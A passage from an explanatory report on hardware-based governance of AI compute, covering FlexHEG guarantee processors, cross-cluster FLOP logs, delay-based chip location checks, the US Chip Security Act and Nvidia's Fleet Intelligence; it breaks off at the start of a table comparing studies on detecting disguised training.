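Petrie's security blocks and the Princeton throttle each do one fixed job. A regulator who later wanted a different kind of rule, such as a cap on training runs, would need new hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would instead put a small general-purpose processor next to the accelerator and let authorised parties change the rules it applies. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) came up with the concept, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report on it, dated April 2025.

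The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts with a problem between rival states. Each might accept limits on AI if it could check that the other was complying, but neither wants foreign inspectors in its data centres, and there may be no third party that both trust. The device would check compliance instead of inspectors, and its designers would publish every detail so that each side could look for hidden weaknesses.

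### The processor and its enclosure

Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, which checks how the owner uses the accelerator. In the most robust version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this component an interlock. It treats the accelerator as a black box, so the interlock's designers don't need to trust the accelerator or understand all of its workings. That would help with the variety of chip designs, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem. The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and controls which other devices receive the keys.

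Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give the best security, but it would take years and need the manufacturer's help. For a version that others could add later, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data-centre companies can already replace these cards, and Amazon fits its own to Nvidia's 72-chip systems. But a network card doesn't carry the NVLink traffic inside a server, so one enclosure would have to hold all of the server's accelerators.

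If sensors in the enclosure detected an attempt to open it, the device would erase its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. Nobody could then use it to sign a false statement, but the accelerator might still work. To enforce a rule, the enclosure would also have to disable the accelerator permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A battery would power the sensors if the owner disconnected the electricity.

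### Proving a claim or enforcing a rule

The guarantee processor produces signed records of the data a device has processed and what the device did with them. Petrie and colleagues call these records receipts. Several processors can combine their receipts into a simpler one. If three devices contributed to a model, the combined receipt could give their total FLOP, or only certify that the total was below 10²⁶. Showing a regulator this last statement would still be usage reporting, but the owner could keep everything else private.

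To enforce a limit, the same processor compares that total with 10²⁶ and blocks any operation that would push it over, so no information about the owner's work has to leave the site.

A developer could also use receipts to show that it had run no training above a threshold, by accounting for everything its chips did, including the time they were idle. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at peak speed. If the receipts covered only three-quarters of that capacity, the unaccounted-for quarter would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3 twice. A developer whose chips all enforced the cap wouldn't need to do this accounting.

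The processor could apply many other rules. One might require testing a model's capabilities periodically during training and stopping the run if the model scored above a limit. Another might let a powerful model leave the device only in encrypted form, readable by approved devices that run it with particular safeguards.

### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Suppose a rule caps any training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. No single accelerator could do that much work in its lifetime, so each guarantee processor has to include the work that other chips put into the data it receives. Petrie and Aarne propose this procedure, to which the last step adds the cap:

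1. The owner switches the accelerator off long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. The count rises as the accelerator works.
4. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the FLOP count for each.
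5. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. Where a session appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
6. The guarantee processor adds up the log and blocks any operation that would take the total past 10²⁶.

The log needs a separate entry for each session because chips send results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with two chips:

| Event | Log with separate entries | Total from the log | Single running total |
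|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP and sends its result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A combines B's result with its own | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and count its first 2,000 twice. During training, chips exchange results thousands of times, so the error would soon far exceed the true count.

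Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would take up roughly 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The log's size could matter more when exchanges are small and frequent. In the earlier calculation for running a model like DeepSeek-V3, each chip exchanges about 6 MB per layer, while a model trained on 100,000 accelerators would have a 2.8 MB log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for whole groups of chips.

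This method handles low-communication training better than a fixed set does. Pods that exchange data only once every 500 steps still attach their logs to each exchange, so the total includes all their work.

#### Data from outside the cluster

Training data come from outside the cluster and have no log. A developer could pass off the results of an earlier run as new training data, and the count would not include the earlier work.

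Petrie and Aarne suggest two remedies. An auditor could inspect the training data and sign its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and the system would check incoming data against the hash. Or the developer could be required to prove that the data had existed for some time, such as three months. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in runs of 10²⁶ would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus the running time. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and say 30 months.) Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, but the interlock would log them to keep the total small.

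Either remedy makes the cap less self-contained. The chip still reveals nothing about its work, but either an auditor has to examine the chip's inputs or the developer has to train on data that are at least three months old.

#### What the total includes

A cap this simple would also block ordinary use. The log stays attached to a trained model's weights, so a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would soon pass the limit while answering users' questions. The rule would have to treat training and use differently, and Petrie and Aarne list recognising training among the checks researchers still need to develop. The log can also miss work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training data.

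The total is only as reliable as the count on each chip. A counter inside the accelerator might be wrong or altered, so Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers. Ideally the processor would be as fast as one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the accelerator's computing power. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) found that changes in timing and memory delays reveal patterns of use even without trusted firmware or counters. This evidence is statistical, so it might expose a badly false count but could not replace an exact one.

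Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could train several models separately and combine them into a larger system. If the parts exchange little data, no device can detect that they belong together. The researchers expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so a regulator could compensate by lowering the cap. They also suggest requiring developers to report basic facts about their training runs, which would bring back some of the reporting the device was meant to avoid.

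### Rules, commitments and permissions

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could take four forms, which differ in who imposes it and who can lift it:

| Form | What happens | Who can lift the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The owner proves that each run stayed below the cap, but the chip does not block larger runs | The owner, by exceeding it and giving no proof |
| General rule | Every device blocks runs above the cap | Whoever can change the ruleset |
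| Binding commitment | The owner imposes the cap for a fixed time, such as six months, and proves that it is in force | Nobody, until the time runs out |
| Discretionary permission | The device blocks larger runs unless an authority has signed a licence | The authority, for one developer at a time |

A general rule applies to everyone, so the people who set it cannot easily single out one owner. Permissions are useful when the decision depends on something the chip can't detect, such as whether a developer has passed an audit. The operating licences described earlier are permissions, as are location rules that depend on a reply from a trusted server. A permission gives the authority that issues it power over particular owners. Petrie and colleagues would limit that power by requiring signatures from several governments, or by accepting a licence from any one of them.

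Binding commitments let owners accept one rule without giving anyone the power to impose later ones. Two rival states could each cap their own training runs on condition that the other did the same. Neither would want to go first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, committing some of their chips each time. If each had 10,000 chips and committed 1,000 per turn, neither would ever have committed more than 1,000 chips beyond the other's total. The states could also promise to renew their commitments well before expiry, so that each would have some warning if the other planned to withdraw.

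### The baseline ruleset

If a device locked completely when its licence or ruleset expired, the people who sign renewals could disable an owner's chips by doing nothing. A baseline ruleset would limit this power by keeping some kinds of computing available whatever happened. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares this baseline to a bill of rights.

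One form would allow any computation in a small cluster. The devices would have to confirm how many of them were connected and that little data could leave the group. The permitted size could roughly match what malicious actors could assemble anyway, for example from consumer graphics cards. A university with 64 accelerators might need no licence if the limit was set that high. But the cluster would be a kind of fixed set, so low-communication training would make it hard to choose a bandwidth limit here too.

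The other form would allow approved workloads, even on clusters too large for unrestricted use. An authority could sign a particular model together with its safeguards, or a widely used scientific simulation. If it approved most popular models, most chips serving users could run without a licence, and owners would need to apply only for development work. However, the authority could never withdraw an approval, even if people discovered long after a model's release that it was dangerous.

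The same permanence makes mistakes in the baseline hard to fix, because nobody could force an owner to install a correction. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, since a generous one would leave little for the other rules to control and a strict one would barely protect owners. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be too hard to implement in early versions of FlexHEG but might be possible later.

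### Rules compared with claims

A claim deters cheating only if someone notices a missing claim and can punish the chip's owner. A terrorist group could hide its chips and prove nothing about them. A government could divert chips to a secret data centre and say they had been lost. A general rule would still apply to those chips wherever they were, so Petrie and colleagues argue that rules can be more secure than claims.

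They make a similar argument about privacy. To punish an owner who stops providing proof, the authorities need a register of who owns which chips. If the chips prevented violations themselves, the register might be unnecessary. In Dalrymple's original vision, the device would enforce an agreed ruleset without sending any information, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

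Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this vision is probably out of reach for early versions. They expect inspectors to check for tampering, which requires a record of where the chips are. They also doubt that a chip could check every important rule by itself, because some rules depend on things that a calculation doesn't reveal, such as malicious intent.

They also admit that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. An ordinary law needs inspectors and courts to enforce it, whereas a new ruleset could reach every chip as a signed file, and could even require reporting to the authorities. Dalrymple (*flexHEG*, 2025) wants devices that do not allow covert surveillance of their owners, and the original vision included permanent restrictions on future rulesets. The 2025 report considers such restrictions infeasible at first,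 because terms like "backdoor" are hard to define precisely enough for a device to check.

The paper concludes that the best way to keep the spirit of the original vision is probably to build devices that only prove claims and perhaps carry binding commitments, with no forced updates. Owners would reveal a little information each time they proved a claim, but they could always decline. An enforced ruleset would reveal nothing at first, but owners might have no say in what the next version required.

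Aarne and Petrie also expect a treaty based on claims to be more stable than one based on rules. If one state secretly found a way to free its chips from a shared ruleset, it could build up a lead while its rivals worked to free theirs. Under a treaty based on claims, the rivals could stop complying as soon as they detected the violation. Rules would be safer only if a violator could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, perhaps within hours. Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible in 2025.

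### Speed, heat and trust in the factory

An interlock has to handle data as fast as the connection it controls. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power would be needed to encrypt each kind of traffic:

| Traffic | Speed (GB/s) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its main memory | 3,000 | about 11% |
| Over NVLink to other accelerators | 900 | about 3% |
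| Over the connection to the host server | 128 | about 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think owners might accept a 1–2% cost increase in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political backing. Encrypting traffic at the network card is therefore much more affordable than encrypting all memory traffic.

Rules that depend on what the chips are calculating need much more detailed records than a FLOP cap does. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a description of each accelerator's operations would grow by about 10 kB per second. For a training run on 100,000 accelerators, that is 1 GB per second, or 86 TB a day, which is too much for every device to store in full. The FLOP log avoids this by recording a single number for each session, but researchers would have to find similar shortcuts for other rules.

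The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooling plate too, but liquid or air would then have to pass through openings that an attacker might use. Large enclosures are easier to design but, like fixed sets, they complicate repairs, because the manufacturer would have to include spares or let someone open the enclosure.

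IBM and Private Machines sell four security devices whose enclosures have the highest rating under a US government standard, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas likewise warned that traditional protections are limited when an attacker has unlimited time with the hardware.

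States would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and foreign observers on site, random allocation of finished devices to buyers, and close examination of about one device in 1,000. The chance that this sample includes at least one altered device is 63% if 1,000 were slipped into production, more than 99% if 5,000 were, and 0.1% if only one was. Sampling therefore works well against someone who needs thousands of chips for a forbidden training run, but it offers little protection against the theft of a model, because one altered device might be enough for that.

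Rival blocs could instead each build a guarantee processor and put both in every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say this might raise overhead from 5% to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, or put one side's enclosure inside the other's.

### Prototypes and funding

Most of the early money came from private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists expected grants of $4.1 million: $2.7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. Earendil was to receive about $1.3 million for two projects, Amodo Design $1.2 million and TamperSec $461,000. Most of the rest was for university research. Longview Philanthropy's *New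 funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2–10 million for work on a wider range of designs, including prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them.

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. These measurements could help check a claim, but a device that only measures power from outside does not control the accelerator's data. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. According to the same article, no FlexHEG projects were active by early 2026 and progress seemed to have stalled, partly because secure hardware is expensive to develop and may bring in little revenue. TamperSec and Earendil were still working on physical protection.

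Software that proves claims about how a chip was used needs less new hardware. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been developing signed records of how a developer trained a model, using security features already in processors. Petrie and colleagues also cite a prototype that tests a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Such software can prove what an owner ran, but it cannot stop the owner from running something else, so enforcement would have to wait until the new hardware is available.

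Petrie and Aarne set out a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of operations and the automated checks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts and testing the result. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that it would take two to four years even if the parts fitted existing servers easily. A project starting at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between late 2028 and late 2030.

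A version built into the accelerator would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training the most advanced models. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, older chips would reach that point between about September 2030 and late 2034.

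## Location checks: reporting a position or letting the chip decide

Checking an accelerator's location needs far less new hardware than a guarantee processor does. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists country-level checks among the mechanisms that chip makers could introduce immediately. These checks are meant for cases like one the paper describes, in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

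A chip that can determine its location could report that location or stop working in a country where it isn't allowed. US lawmakers have considered both options.

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite signals hardly reach inside a data centre, so the main proposals locate a chip by timing messages instead. A reference server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs and returns, as in attestation. The messages cannot travel faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

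Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number. Light travels about 3,000 km in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In practice it is nearer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. If the chip and the network equipment take 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit falls to 800 km, and bends in the cables usually reduce it further. A cautious regulator would still rely on the 1,500 km figure, because it holds whatever route the message takes. If the server is in Singapore, that figure is enough to show that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

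Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. If congestion stretches the round trip to 40 milliseconds, the test shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, which is too wide a range to tell Singapore from Beijing. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. It is harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out.

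Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. Chips that an approved company sold to a forbidden one across the street would still pass the check.

If an owner extracted the chip's private key, a prompt reply would no longer show where the chip was.

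### Reports, private checks and locks

In the simplest arrangement, a position report, the server times the chip's reply and the server's operator records the result. The operator learns which chip replied, when, and roughly where it was, but not what it was calculating. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips.

In a private check, the chip does the timing instead of the servers. It sends a random number to several reference servers without identifying itself, times how long each takes to sign and return the number, and compares the result with a stored list of permitted places. It then signs a statement that contains only the words "allowed area". A regulator might learn that the chip was in one of 40 approved countries, but not which one.

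Keeping the location private makes the check less precise. A server still receives the network address that a request came from, which often reveals the city, so the chip would have to send its requests through a relay. If the relay added 5 milliseconds to the round trip, the distance limit would grow by 750 km. The check also relies on the chip's own clock, which designers would have to protect from the owner.

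A location lock uses the same measurement, but the chip doesn't report the result to anyone. The chip stops working if it can't confirm that it is in an allowed area.

| Arrangement | What measures the delay | What outsiders learn | Outside the allowed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position report | the server | which chip replied, when, and roughly where | the chip keeps working, and officials can investigate |
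| Private check | the chip | that the chip is in an allowed area | the chip keeps working but cannot produce the statement |
| Location lock | the chip | that some chip sent a request | the chip stops |

Mistakes matter much more with a lock than with a position report. If network trouble made 0.1% of 10,000 chips fail a daily check, an official reading position reports would see ten entries to query or ignore. A lock would stop all ten chips, along with any training run that needed them. Designers could add a grace period, so that a chip kept running for a week after its last successful check, but a smuggled chip would also run for that week. A data centre with no outside connection could use the lock only if someone installed a trusted reference server inside it.

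### Who controls the reference servers

With a location lock, no official has to approve each chip, but the chip still needs responses from the servers. Each response in effect licenses the chip to run for a short time in only one region. If the operator shut down the servers around Singapore, every locked chip there would stop when its grace period ended, even though none had moved.

If requests are anonymous, the operator can't single out a chip by its identity, but it can still ignore requests from a particular network address or switch off the servers near a particular city. A relay hides the address but doesn't help against a regional shutdown, because only nearby servers can confirm where a chip is.

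Governments could divide the job among several operators. Suppose three operators each run servers in a region:

- If the chip accepts an answer from any one of them, all three would have to withdraw to stop it, but a single dishonest operator could vouch for chips in the wrong country.
- If the chip needs answers from all three, no operator can vouch for it alone, but any one of them can stop it.
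- If the chip needs two answers, it takes two operators to do either.

### Foster's plan and the Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In the spring of 2025 he told Reuters about a planned bill that would require regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. He said that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts agreed. According to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, the Commerce Department would have had six months to settle the technical details. The plan relied on signal delays to identify the country a chip was in, and a chip in an unauthorised country would have stopped working. Foster conceded that blocking chips remotely would be technically difficult. Nvidia said at the time that it could not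 track its products after selling them.

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. The bill would require chip makers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster co-sponsored the bill, but it did not include the start-up lock.

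The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes it at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count, and so would delay-based checks. The Commerce Department would choose, and one mechanism would be enough. A chip could therefore comply without any new technology. The committee also gave the department more time:

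| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | one year | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | one year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | one year | two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | mandatory if appropriate | optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

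Companies would have to report to BIS only if a mechanism could not rule out that a prohibited user had the chip, after a reasonable time to check or repair it, or if there was evidence of tampering. But the text also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, including those that pass the check.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to the long deadlines and to the word "periodic", because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The Malaysian case supports the second objection, since the chips were in the right place when it mattered and were moved afterwards. A daily delay check would have started failing soon after the shipment, whereas an annual audit might have missed the move for months.

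### The annual defence bill

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Representative Huizenga (2026) submitted a chip security amendment to the House version that would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms. In July, Senator Banks's office said in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that a package of changes to the Senate version would include the Act and two other bills, one restricting sales of advanced chips to China and the other restricting chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

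Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the package, leaving Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. On 4 December Congress was expected to release the combined bill within days, so the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Faisal writes that the Act directs the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the choice of mechanisms appears to have survived.

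### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, Heritage Foundation, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, so "untested" is too strong. The demonstration does not show that the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might be trying to deceive it. But the committee text requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that auditors could cover sites with no network connection. The association's objection is therefore a better argument against making every chip report its location than against the bill as written.

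Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly cite the scale of smuggling. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill on the grounds that China has repeatedly obtained American chips despite the controls and used them to power its companies' AI models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Six companies that track sensitive shipments also back the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argue that it would make American chip companies more competitive, though the tracking companies might also gain customers from it.

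In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had agreed in technical discussions that the company could implement the bill's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster's version of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill. His account is easier to believe because Nvidia now promotes a tool to customers that does part of what the bill requires.

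### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring large groups of accelerators. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program streams telemetry to a portal that Nvidia runs. The program is open source, so customers can check what it sends. Nvidia describes the data as read-only and under the customer's control.

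Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the program collects, including identifiers for each server and accelerator, such as the accelerator's serial number, and the server's public network address, which roughly indicates its location. The list contains no measured position or delay. However, The Decoder reported that the software works out location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) likewise says the system uses delay as well as telemetry. Both reports are consistent with the list if Nvidia's servers measure the delay.

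The program also collects a lot of data unrelated to location: how busy each accelerator is, how much energy it uses, how much data it exchanges over NVLink, and how often its matrix circuits are active at each level of precision. Anyone with these figures could estimate how much training the owner was doing. A regulator who wanted only a position report would not need them.

Fleet Intelligence can also check that nobody has tampered with an accelerator. Every day, or on request, the chip signs measurements of its condition, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers this attestation on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100, for which it has to rely on reports from software on the owner's server.

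The service had been optional for all customers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date. It says the service already monitors more than 100,000 accelerators. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that products are where they should be. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the service if it helped customers get export approval.

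None of these checks shows who is using a chip. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can pass every location test while a customer in China rents it over the internet. In November 2026, BIS issued separate rules on remote access, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

Fleet Intelligence can't enforce a location rule either. Tom's Hardware notes that if Nvidia found some of its chips in China, it could not use the software to switch them off, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This would revive the lock from Foster's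 original plan and require Nvidia, which publicly opposes kill switches, to build it.

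## Which rules a single chip can apply without outside information

Rules differ in how much outside information a chip needs to apply them. An H800 limits the speed of its links without any, while a location lock needs replies from nearby servers. Some rules depend on facts that no chip can establish.

| Rule | What the chip needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum arithmetic speed | nothing from outside | The chip's own circuits set the speed |
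| Maximum link speed | nothing from outside | The data pass through the chip's own connections |
| Maximum number of operations on this chip | nothing from outside | A counter on the chip can record them |
| Approved firmware only | nothing from outside | The chip already holds the public key for checking signatures |
| Allowance of work | a signed message | The chip can count down an amount, but someone else has to grant it |
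| Approved programs only | a signed list | The chip can compare a program with the list, but someone else has to write the list |
| Expiry date | a signed message and a trusted clock | The message contains the last permitted day, not today's date |
| Maximum cluster size | trustworthy data from other chips | A chip's own connections may reach only its neighbours |
| Maximum total training compute | trustworthy data from other chips | Other chips do nearly all the work |
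| Ban on a purpose, such as designing weapons | facts no chip can establish | The same calculations can serve harmless and harmful purposes |
| Ban on certain beneficiaries | facts no chip can establish | A customer can act on someone else's behalf |
| Limit on one customer across several providers | facts no chip can establish | A chip has no record of what the customer rents elsewhere |

Even the first four rules require the chip to protect its settings and records from its owner. For example, an owner could get around a limit on operations if restarting the chip reset its counter to zero. These rules also apply to a single chip, whereas the EU's threshold applies to all the computing used to train a model, which a developer spreads over thousands of chips.

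### One chip's share of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The developer needs about 32,000 chips, and each does 0.003% of the work.

A regulator could try to prevent the run by capping the operations on every chip, but the developer could respond by using more chips:

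| Cap per chip (FLOP) | Chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days until a chip at this speed reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²¹ | 33,000 | 87 |
| 10²¹ | 100,000 | 29 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 million | 3 |

Leading developers already have more than 100,000 H100s, so the cap would have to be below 10²¹ operations to stop them. A chip answering users' questions at a quarter of this example's speed would reach 10²¹ operations in less than four months and then stop permanently. Without the cap, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations over five years, five times one chip's share of the forbidden run.

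The regulator could let the cap reset every 90 days, but this would in effect limit average speed. With a cap of 10²¹ per period, the same 32,000 chips could finish the run in about nine months.

Lower thresholds make the problem worse. The lapsed US order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, which 32 chips could reach in 90 days. A per-chip cap low enough to prevent that would make the chips nearly useless. Counting operations also does not show whether the data are biological.

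### Totals across chips and providers

A chip can apply a cap on total training compute only if it receives reliable figures from the other chips in the run. If half the chips in a 32,000-chip run falsely reported no work, the reported total would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the run could continue. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that FlexHEG devices authenticate the data they exchange.

The chips can be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. Seven such sites would be enough for the run in this example, so a rule that exempted sites of that size could miss it.

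The sites could also belong to different companies. If the developer rented 11,000 chips from each of three cloud providers for 90 days, each provider would supply about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of just over 10²⁶. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that a provider can use billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. But those records cover only the provider's own chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists detecting work split across accounts, providers and clusters as an unsolved problem.

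If every provider's chips kept FlexHEG's compute logs, a regulator could use them to add up the work behind a single model. The logs would not show that three models developed on three providers' chips belonged to the same customer. Finding that out would require comparing the providers' customer records, which is usage reporting.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

A cap would interfere less with ordinary service if the chip could recognise training operations and count only those. Some physical differences could help it do so. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference, because the computer must also work out how to correct the model. Training on many chips also tends to alternate regularly between calculating and exchanging data.

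Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that sort work into categories, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who described the result more loosely as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues cite *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which tested something else.

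Weiss and colleagues used records of 3,430 jobs, all of them AI training, on a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their classifiers had to identify the neural network that was running from readings such as each accelerator's power use, temperature and memory use. The best ones were right at least 95% of the time. Tang, Chen and colleagues describe in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) how their team made the records by running 26 kinds of common neural network and labelling the results.

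The 95% therefore measures how well a classifier can tell one network in training from another. The test included no chatbots answering users and no weather simulations, so it gives no error rate for telling training from other work. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because Weiss and colleagues divided the data by accelerator, not by job. If two accelerators worked on the same job, readings from one could have been in the training data and readings from the other in the test data.

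Heim and colleagues had doubts about applying such results to commercial data centres, because the researchers who produced them had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer types of hardware than a cloud company would have. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

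### Users who disguise their work

Three studies tested whether AI training can be detected, as a training cap would require, including when users try to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of the chip's own measurements once a second on nine Nvidia chip models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

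| Study | Main result | Disguised training |
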